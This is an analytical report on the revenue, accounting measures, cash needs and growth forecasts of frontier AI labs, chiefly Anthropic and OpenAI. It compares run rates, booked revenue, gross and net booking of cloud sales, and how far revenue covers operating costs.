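# Revenue growth and investor finance at frontier AI labs

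## What labs earn, spend and borrow: the terms and the accounting

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or divisions of larger companies, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build competing models. The labs sell access to these models, and their sales have grown very fast. Their largest cost is compute, which is processing capacity on specialised chips in data centres.

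A lab has to order compute well before it knows what customers will pay for the resulting models. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Its longest commitments run to 2045, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

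Someone other than customers therefore has to pay in the meantime. Investors buy shares, lenders make loans, and chip makers and cloud companies put money into firms that then buy their products. All of them are relying on sales they expect years from now. The main questions in frontier AI finance are who provides this money, how well founded their expectations are, and whether better models bring in more of it. OpenAI and Anthropic need outside money most because, unlike Google and Meta, they have no older businesses whose profits can cover much of their AI spending.

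### What a lab sells and what it buys

Most people meet these companies through subscriptions, a fixed monthly fee for one person or one office seat. Businesses that build a model into their own software usually pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Anthropic had about $3.8 billion of metered sales in 2025 and $789 million of subscriptions, according to Reuters reporters who had seen a draft of its share prospectus (*Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, Business Standard, 2026). The metered share was 83% by the first half of 2026, The Irish Times reported. Advertising is a newer source of revenue. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that they were heading for $1 billion a year, according to a Russian summary of the press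 coverage, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic has no advertising business (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

Revenue forecasts are harder to trust when more of the revenue is metered, because metered customers can cut their bills sharply within hours by sending the model less work, whereas subscriptions renew until somebody cancels them.

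A lab pays for compute to serve its customers and to research and train new models. It also pays its staff, partly in shares, and pays fees to the partners who resell its models. Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving paying customers and an estimated $5.9 billion or more on training, research and its own use of Claude.

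Accountants treat these two uses of compute differently. The cost of serving customers goes into "cost of revenue". Gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost, was about 85% for Anthropic in that half-year. Training goes into research and development, below the gross margin line. Ordinary software companies book their development costs the same way, but they can sell one product for years. *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, cites a disclosure that models less than about six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a lab has to replace its product that often, some of its training spending looks like a cost of current sales. To show the effect, the newsletter moved an arbitrary half of research and development into cost of revenue, which lowered the gross margin to 55.5%.

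### Where the money comes from

Every dollar that a lab pays out has to come from somewhere, which gives an identity:

spending = revenue + outside finance + cash drawn down

Outside finance is money from sources other than customers, mainly new shares, debt and investment by suppliers. Cash drawn down is the fall in the lab's bank balance over the period, so it is negative when the balance grows. The identity is true by definition, whether or not the spending is wise.

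In its first year, a hypothetical lab receives $10 billion from customers, raises $20 billion by selling new shares, and spends $25 billion. It saves the remaining $5 billion, so 25 = 10 + 20 − 5. In the second year, customers pay $20 billion, investors supply only $10 billion, and the lab spends $35 billion. It uses up its $5 billion in savings, so 35 = 20 + 10 + 5. Revenue coverage, meaning revenue divided by operating costs, rises from 40% to 57% (treating all the spending as operating cost), but spending exceeds revenue by $15 billion in both years. If investors supply nothing in the third year, the lab cannot spend more than its customers pay.

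Anthropic has raised far more outside money than it has needed so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total raised at $141 billion and the amount still held at $131 billion. On those figures, only about $10 billion of outside money has gone on costs that customers did not cover. Anthropic is holding almost all of the rest to pay for compute it has promised to buy.

### Five measures of one business

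Measures of how a lab is doing can differ by tens of billions of dollars for the same company and period. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, makes it possible to compare them. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) collects the half-year figures. Anthropic gave investors the annualised figure in August, according to Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026).

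| Measure | What it counts | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | Sales booked in a past period under accounting rules | $16.3 billion, January to June 2026 |
| Annualised revenue (run rate) | A recent month's or week's sales scaled up to a year | Over $65 billion, end of July 2026 |
| Operating loss | Operating costs minus revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments | $0.7 billion, January to June 2026 |
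| Net loss | The loss after all of those items | $80.7 billion, January to June 2026 |
| Operating cash flow | Cash that the business took in minus cash that it paid out, before equipment purchases | $3.9 billion taken in, January to June 2026 |

US rules require an auditor to check the full-year accounts in a prospectus but not the part-year figures, so the half-year numbers are best treated as the company's own statements. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and nearly everything known about its finances comes from unnamed people or from documents it gave investors that reporters later saw.

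**Annualised revenue**, or run rate, measures the current pace of sales. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of metered fees by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the two, according to the prospectus definition that OnlyCFO quotes. The figure comes from customer usage and active subscriptions rather than the accounts. When growth is fast, it far exceeds the year's booked revenue. If a lab sells $1 billion in January and 20% more in each following month, it sells $7.4 billion in December. Its run rate is then $89 billion, but its revenue for the year is under $40 billion. Anthropic announced a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and booked $4.6 billion of revenue for that year. Usage can fall as quickly as it rises, and customers have not contracted to keep buying at December's pace.

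**Operating loss** is the closest measure of whether customers pay for current operations. Labs also publish "adjusted" versions. Anthropic's leaves out the shares it pays to staff and its non-cash gifts to charity, which turned the $0.7 billion operating loss into a $1.6 billion profit. Staff would presumably want cash if they got no shares, so the unadjusted figure is safer for judging whether sales cover costs.

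**Net loss** can rise sharply for reasons that have little to do with a lab's operations. Suppose investors lend a lab $1 billion through convertible notes, which are loans they can later swap for 1% of its shares. If the company is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth what the investors lent. If new investors then value the company at $500 billion, the notes are worth $5 billion, and a lab that carries them at their current value has to book the $4 billion increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company. The loss records value that has passed from the existing owners to the noteholders, and a fall in the valuation would produce a gain. Revaluations of this kind account for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's half-year net loss, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Their description of the charge as one-time seems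 too generous, because Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives a net loss of $42.0 billion for 2025 against an operating loss of $8.1 billion. The charge can recur for as long as such notes are outstanding and the valuation keeps rising.

**Cash flow** can look better than the operating loss because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. Anthropic's share-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the half-year. Subtracting the $482 million it spent on equipment from its operating cash flow leaves free cash flow, which OnlyCFO calculates at $3.4 billion. The identity above uses this measure.

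None of the five includes what a lab has promised to spend later. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy compute in future years, and its cost enters the loss figures only as the supplier delivers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases were $900.9 billion in a November version of the prospectus.

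### Sales through cloud partners

Many businesses buy AI models through their existing cloud accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the lab. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, uses the accounting professor Francine McKenna's standard example to show how labs record these sales. A customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI, for certain partner sales, records only its own share, which is called net booking. US accounting rules allow both. The choice depends on which party controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the service. Anthropic says that it is the "principal" in these sales and that the cloud platforms are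 only channels.

Whether a lab books revenue gross or net does not change its loss, but it changes almost every ratio built on revenue. Suppose a cloud provider keeps $16 of a $100 sale and the lab has $120 of other costs. With gross booking, the lab reports revenue of $100, costs of $136 and coverage (revenue divided by costs) of 74%. With net booking, it reports revenue of $84, costs of $120 and coverage of 70%. It loses $36 either way. Gross booking also lowers the revenue multiple (valuation divided by annualised revenue), which makes the same share price look cheaper.

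In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in a leaked memo that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was inflated by about $8 billion. Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars* (2026) observed that the remaining $22 billion would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI, which claimed $24 to 25 billion.

The prospectus now allows a rough check of Dresser's figure. Cloud sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, and all sales and marketing spending, including partners' fees, came to $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Even if all of that spending went to partners, net booking would have cut revenue by a fifth. Dresser's figure implies a cut of more than a quarter, so it looks too high unless she meant some wider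 adjustment. Her underlying complaint is sound, though, and the correction is growing. For 2025, Reuters put the platforms' share at 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Fees to channel partners then rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about a third of that half-year's cloud sales, so no fixed discount converts Anthropic's revenue into an OpenAI-style figure.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

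In late September 2026, Axios, Reuters and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, put the figure for the end of September at close to $50 billion. The difference of roughly $20 billion did not come from lost sales or restated accounts.

The accounts agree that the higher number came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue, as Mills's sources put it, so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. They differ on who did it. In the Financial Times version, which Exame summarises, investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards and reached $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told them that revenue had grown by more than 70%, and somebody applied that growth to the $40 billion, which gives the $68 billion that CNBC had reported. But a person familiar with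 the matter told Reuters that OpenAI itself had indicated a figure approaching $70 billion at a separate investor event, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to Reuters, and no named official explains the change in any of these accounts. The investor documents are the closest available source to a first-hand record.

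Later figures fit the lower run rate of $50 billion. OpenAI told investors that its run rate grew 77% during the third quarter, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). If the run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $28 billion at the end of June, and steady growth between the two would have brought in roughly $9.8 billion over the quarter. In November, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an unnamed source who put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Growth in the run rate from $40 billion to $68 billion would have brought in about $13.5 billion. The $50 billion therefore matches the revenue OpenAI books, and the $70 billion seems to be an estimate of what customers paid OpenAI and its partners together.

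Investors still treated the difference as news about demand. Share prices were already down on 8 October and fell further after the report. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, closed down 5.5%, and the cloud company CoreWeave closed down 8%. Older OpenAI figures require the same care. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth* reported that when the company announced that total in June 2025, its spokesperson said it excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. Any comparison of the two labs therefore has to state the date of each figure, whether it is booked or annualised, and whether it includes the partners' share.

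The rest of this report first covers how fast the labs' revenue has grown and how much of their costs it can cover. It then covers share sales, debt and supplier contracts, and whether better models let labs raise money more cheaply. Finally, it combines these in a model of the feedback loop in which progress raises expectations, higher expectations bring in funding for compute, and more compute leads to further progress, and uses it to examine what would interrupt the loop.

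## How fast lab revenue has grown

Among companies that sell little besides AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts every other dedicated model developer below $1 billion of annualised revenue in late 2025 or 2026. Six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what the two American labs earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Google and Meta sell AI inside much larger businesses, so the growth record below covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

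### Booked revenue by year and by quarter

Anthropic's yearly figures are audited and come from its prospectus, as reported by Daily Sabah (2026). OpenAI's 2024 figure comes from Reuters, via Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025). Its 2025 figure is an estimate its executives gave that autumn, reported in The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI* (2025). The 2026 forecast has the weakest source, a market blog's account of what OpenAI told investors (Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026)).

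| Year | Anthropic | Growth | OpenAI | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4x | $3.7 billion | – |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9x | Over $13 billion (expected) | About 3.5x |
| 2026 | $33.24 billion in nine months | 13.1x on the same months of 2025 | About $35 billion (full-year forecast) | About 2.7x |

Anthropic's growth rate rose each year even though its sales were already far larger than the year before. This is unusual because companies nearly always grow more slowly as they get bigger. The quarterly figures are less smooth. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, which copied them from the prospectus. Its 2025 figures come from Fortune (2026) and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026), or were calculated by subtraction. An unnamed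 person gave Bloomberg the $10 billion figure for OpenAI's third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's other two entries were calculated from the growth rates that The Straits Times printed with that figure.

| Quarter | Anthropic | Change on previous quarter | OpenAI | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | – | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | About $3.4 billion | – |
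| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | About $6.7 billion | – |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $10 billion | Nearly 50% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. A larger base explains only part of the fall, because revenue also rose by fewer dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Four quarters of 47% growth would still multiply revenue by about 4.6. Growth was almost exactly as fast in late 2025, so the first half of 2026 looks like a surge on top of already fast growth.

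The press mostly quoted the year-on-year rise in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which was more than 1,100%. That figure hides the slowdown, because even with no growth from the second quarter, revenue would have been more than eight times that of a year earlier.

### Run rates and Epoch AI's 3x estimate

Annualised revenue figures are available more often, although the companies choose when to announce them. Most of the figures below come from company statements or press reports of them. The exceptions are Anthropic's October figure, which Sacra estimated, and OpenAI's figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025, which are Epoch AI's totals for both labs minus Anthropic's share.

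| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | – | $2 billion |
| End of 2024 | About $1 billion | About $5.5 billion |
| Mid-2025 | $3 billion (May) | $10 billion (June) |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion |
| April 2026 | $30 billion | $24 to 25 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | – |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | – |
| End of September 2026 | – | Close to $50 billion |
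| End of October 2026 | $80 billion (estimate) | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | About $50 billion |

The run rates Anthropic announced are consistent with the revenue it later booked. Second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate that Fortune (2026) reports for May. The same calculation gives $68 billion for the third quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts the run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. If the third-quarter average was only a little above the end-of-July level, sales cannot have grown very fast in August and September, which dates the slowdown to those months.

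The often quoted rule of thumb that frontier lab revenue triples every year goes back to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), which covers only OpenAI. Epoch used its public database of AI companies, which its staff compile from executives' statements, company announcements and press reports, rating each entry "Confident" or "Likely". It compared two models of OpenAI's revenue run rate since March 2023, one with a constant growth rate and one in which the rate changes once.

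A curve whose growth rate changes partway always fits at least as well as one with a constant rate, so the analysts used a test that penalizes extra parameters. The test was the Bayesian Information Criterion, BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters in the model, n the number of data points and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The model with a rate change had the lower, and therefore better, score, and it placed the change at the end of 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew at 13.8x a year before then (90% interval 9.5x to 20x) and at 3.2x a year from then until August 2025 (3.0x to 3.4x). The analysts calculated these intervals from thousands of random resamples of the data, so the intervals reflect scatter in the reported numbers but do not allow for a change in the business.

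Epoch AI later fitted growth rates for both labs from the date each reached $1 billion of annualised revenue. It estimated 3.4x a year for OpenAI and 10x for Anthropic, and projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7x a year after July 2025, which would have delayed the crossover to December. Anthropic passed OpenAI's stated run rate in April 2026. OpenAI disputed that comparison because the labs book revenue differently, but by May the gap was too large for booking to explain. Both projected dates were therefore too late, and adjusting for a slowdown increased the error.

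You and Bye add the two labs' run rates together so that one lab taking customers from the other does not count as growth. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These figures imply growth of 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annual pace of 7.5x in 2026. The August total includes more than $40 billion for OpenAI, which investors had apparently adjusted upwards to match Anthropic's accounting. On OpenAI's own accounting, its run rate appears to have been about $34 billion at the end of July. Using that figure lowers the total to about $99 billion and does not much change the growth estimate.

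Growth has since slowed. With Sacra's $80 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI, the combined run rate at the end of October was about $130 billion, 1.3 times the July figure. That is a pace of 3x a year, back to the old rule of thumb, though it depends on one outside estimate. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $80 billion, a pace of only about 2.3x a year.

### Why customers spend more

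The surge of early 2026 came mainly from coding agents, programs that use a model to write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. You and Bye date it to around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many programmers to give them real work. They compare it to the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product, and reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023. Its growth fell back to about 3x the following year.

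Agents raise revenue because most business customers pay per token. A person who asks a chatbot a question uses a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. An agent reads files, tries a change, reads the error message and tries again, and the customer pays for every step. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described customers deploying more agents to complete more steps, and said business customers account for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

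Most of Anthropic's growth seems to come from existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September. This measure divides what the customers of a year ago spend now by what they spent then, counting those who left as zero. Established software companies usually report not far above 100%. At 900%, a group that spent $1 million a year ago now spends $9 million. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September was about 13 times that of the previous twelve months. If the two figures cover the same customers and periods, about 70% of current revenue comes from customers of a year ago, and the rest from new ones.

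The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic also grew, from just over 950 in the year to September 2025 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Around 250 of the customers in the later period spent at least $10 million. More than half of the $100,000 customers used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, compared with around 30% in the last quarter of 2025. Customers who use several products are harder to lose, but high retention in a business that charges by usage only reflects past usage. A customer whose bill grew ninefold in a year has an obvious reason to review it, and some organisations have already cut back because of consumption costs, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

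Revenue is the price per token times the number of tokens sold, so falling prices reduce it unless customers buy more tokens. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or by about two-thirds a year. For revenue to triple in a year at that rate, customers have to buy about nine times as many tokens. The average price falls less than this because customers move to newer, more expensive models. Recent models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, for instance.

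A price cut increases revenue only if usage rises enough to more than offset it, so a lab that halves its price needs usage to more than double. OpenAI cut prices sharply in 2026 and its revenue rose by almost half in the third quarter, but it also released GPT-6 in September and promoted its agents to businesses. The published figures do not separate the effects of these three changes. A price cut can also win customers from a rival without enlarging the market.

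Labs cannot sell tokens without the chips to produce them. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. A company pays that premium when it needs more capacity than it has ordered, so Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown may reflect a shortage of chips as well as weaker demand or competition from OpenAI.

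Evidence on competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic had 60.1% of spending on AI tokens in the week to 11 October, according to data from Ramp, a business payments company, reported by Daily Sabah. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models, OpenAI had nearly 60% of the two labs' combined total in the weeks after GPT-6 came out and about 35% by early December, according to Freedom Bunker's description of a Wall Street Journal chart. Each source covers only part of the market, and OpenRouter probably exaggerates swings in share because its developers can switch models much more easily than a company with its own integration.

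Anthropic would probably lose some revenue if it enforced its terms of service. Mint (2026) reported that the company estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated those terms. That is $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the first nine months' sales. Other AI developers probably account for part of it, because they can train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has been working to limit. If Anthropic had removed every customer who broke its terms during the third quarter, and they made up 6% of revenue, growth would have been about 38% instead of 47%. This would be a one-time loss and would not affect the growth of the remaining business.

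### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI had close to $50 billion of annualised revenue at the end of September and about the same at the end of November. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 3 December, and Hindustan Times also ran it as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). One unnamed person told the Journal that the November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had confirmed the September figure in an interview. The November figure and the missed target come only from unnamed people, though OpenAI's spokesman disputed neither when he responded to the story.

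The Journal's sources blame the stall in large part on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the model that followed GPT-6. They say consumers and businesses both increased their spending by less than the company had expected.

This explanation has a timing problem. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 on 17 November, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Customers could use the model for only the last two weeks of the two-month period, so it cannot explain why sales were flat in October. The launch can explain a missed target if OpenAI had counted on it to raise sales before the end of the year. For October, it seems more likely that the burst of buying after GPT-6 had ended, or that Anthropic won back some of the developers who had switched.

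Gupta also reports that OpenAI mistakenly discounted the use of GPT-6.2 for most subscribers at launch, according to Tibo Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive. After the correction, subscribers would reach their usage limits 40% faster on one version of the model and 25% faster on another. The error may have slightly reduced late November sales, because heavy users who had not yet reached their limits had no reason to buy extra credits. OpenAI has not said whether the error affected sales.

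OpenAI pointed to advertising as a source of growth, with a run rate of $3 billion. That figure was based on a single day, Cyber Monday, and Friar said at an Axios event that it would take a while to become a steady rate. The advertising run rate had reached $2 billion less than a month before. If OpenAI's total includes advertising, then subscriptions and metered sales together must have shrunk slightly during the autumn for the total to stay flat.

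Booked revenue keeps growing for a time after the run rate goes flat. If OpenAI sells at a pace of $50 billion a year throughout the fourth quarter, it will book $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. First-quarter revenue was probably about $5.7 billion, judging by the run rates at the start and end of the quarter. The four quarters would then add up to $34.9 billion, so the reported forecast of about $35 billion for 2026 looks within reach. The 2027 forecast given to the same investors, about $105 billion, is much harder to reach. If the run rate grew steadily from $50 billion, it would have to end 2027 near $190 billion, about 3.8 times as high.

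### Company forecasts and what happened

Reporters have obtained forecasts from both Anthropic and OpenAI that can be tested against later results. In mid-2025, Palazzolo and Efrati recalled in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that the companies' projections for that year had sounded crazy six months earlier, but they turned out to be too low. The growth forecasts for 2026 come from press reports on investor documents, as cited by Epoch AI, and the second-quarter projection comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

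| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue: about $2 billion in the "base case" | $4.59 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 revenue: over $12 billion | Over $13 billion (expected in November 2025) |
| Anthropic, growth in 2026: 4x or less | Nine months already 7.3x all of 2025 |
| OpenAI, growth in 2026: about 2.2x | About 2.7x on the latest reported forecast |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 revenue: $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |
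| OpenAI, revenue and user targets: reported in April 2026 | Missed |
| OpenAI, Q4 2026 run rate: about $62 billion | About $50 billion at the end of November |

Amodei's informal prediction was also cautious. In December 2025 he told Fortune that Anthropic would quite likely pass OpenAI's revenue within a year, and it did so about five months later.

The full-year forecasts that labs gave investors were too low, while OpenAI's internal targets for 2026 were too high. A company about to sell shares gains from a forecast it can beat, whereas managers often set internal targets high to push their sales staff. OpenAI could therefore beat its early budget for 2026 and miss its own targets twice in the same year. A second reason for the errors is that forecasting one lab's revenue also requires forecasting its market share. OpenAI's April miss came while Anthropic's sales of coding agents were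 growing rapidly.

These results don't give outsiders a simple way to correct the labs' forecasts. Doubling Anthropic's 2025 forecast would have been about right, but doubling OpenAI's autumn target would have been wrong by a factor of 2.5. The longest-range forecast remains untested. Internal documents from 2024 showed OpenAI reaching $100 billion of revenue in 2029, and a year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested 2027.

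### How far the trend can run

The best argument for extrapolating is that the labs' combined revenue has at least tripled every year since 2023, even though sceptics had good reasons to expect a slowdown each time. A new technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve, growing fast in the middle and levelling off at the end. You and Bye suggest that if each large improvement in models opens a new market with its own curve, total revenue can keep growing at a steady rate while each market saturates. Chatbots were the first such market and coding agents the second. The next could be agents that complete large projects or do office work outside programming. You and Bye cite an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. That is less than 0.2% of world output, so customers have plenty of room to spend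 more.

The argument assumes that new markets will arrive on time, but two cases are too few to predict when they will. Revenue growth was about 3x in 2024, between the two cases, so a gap need not be a disaster. But both labs are now so much larger that a pause would show up quickly, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its growth rate "may not be sustainable", as Kahawatungu (2026) reported.

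The main dispute is whether growth comes from better models or from wider adoption of existing ones. You and Bye expect that if model progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because many potential customers have not yet adopted existing models. There is some evidence against this from OpenAI, whose revenue did not rise for two months in the autumn even though it had a well-liked model that many businesses had not yet bought. That evidence is limited, because OpenAI's customers could move to a rival whose models were also improving, while an industry-wide halt would leave them nowhere better to go. Still, a forecast for any one lab cannot rely on wider adoption of existing models to keep revenue growing.

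You and Bye calculate, though not as a forecast, that AI revenue growing 3x a year would equal the present size of the world economy in about six years. Either growth slows well before then, or AI changes the economy so much that comparisons with today's are no longer meaningful. A nearer test is whether combined annualised revenue reaches their figure of $300 billion by August 2027. They think that at that level AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models then stopped improving. Reaching it from about $130 billion at the end of October 2026 requires growth of about 2.7x a year, a little slower than the latest three-month pace and faster than Anthropic's alone.

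The supply of chips may limit the labs' revenue growth before customer demand does. According to an Epoch AI analysis of who uses AI chips, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than worldwide production has grown because they started with a small share of the total. Within a few years they may hold a much larger share, and after that their compute can grow only about as fast as worldwide production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require what Epoch calls a dramatic economic change. To keep tripling revenue after that, the labs would have to earn much more from each chip, either by charging more for the work their models do or by doing the same work with less computing.

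## How much of their spending labs can pay for from revenue

Revenue coverage is the share of a lab's operating costs that its sales pay for. Outside finance pays for the rest, either as it arrives or out of cash left over from earlier fundraising. Fast sales growth does not show that coverage is high, because the labs' costs have grown too. A common claim is that current sales cover only a small part of costs, because labs set their budgets by what they might earn years from now. Measuring revenue coverage is a way to test that claim.

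### Coverage at Anthropic and OpenAI

Neither lab publishes its coverage. The percentages below are calculations from reported revenue and operating results, using this formula:

coverage = revenue ÷ (revenue + operating loss)

An operating profit counts as a negative loss, so coverage is above 100%. If a lab reports only its operating margin m (operating result divided by revenue), coverage is 1 ÷ (1 − m). For example, a margin of −150% gives 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%.

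Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as reported by Financial Express, with the first quarter of 2026 calculated by subtraction. OpenAI's annual figures come from leaked audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron says the Financial Times independently verified the documents. OpenAI's quarterly figures come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw, as Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

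| Period | Anthropic revenue | Operating result | Coverage | OpenAI revenue | Operating result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | −0.55 | 7% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | 11% | 3.7 | −8.78 | 30% |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | 36% | 13.07 | −20.92 | 38% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | 74% | – | – | – |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | 109% | About 6.7 | −10.1 (adjusted) | 40% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | −0.69 | 96% | – | – | – |
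| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | 97% | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) | 48% |

The share of Anthropic's operating costs covered by revenue rose from 11% to 96% in about two years. The 2025 share would be 41% excluding the $1.5 billion Anthropic set aside to settle a copyright suit by authors. From the start of 2023 to September 2026, revenue covered about three-quarters of its operating costs.

OpenAI's coverage has risen too, but more slowly, and its loss in dollars is still growing. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* described the third-quarter losses as narrowing, but they narrowed only relative to revenue. Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and its costs by about $4.1 billion, or roughly $1.25 of extra cost for each extra dollar of revenue. At that ratio coverage can keep improving, but the loss cannot shrink until each extra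 dollar of revenue comes with less than a dollar of extra cost.

### Why the two labs' figures are not strictly comparable

OpenAI's 2026 losses are adjusted figures, unlike Anthropic's. Adjusted figures normally exclude share-based pay, but OpenAI has not published what it excludes. Counting each $1 billion of excluded costs would lower its third-quarter coverage by about two percentage points. It is fairer to compare OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's adjusted margins, which Asianet Newsable reports as about 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Those margins are equivalent to coverage of 123% and 118%, so the gap between the labs is wider than the table shows.

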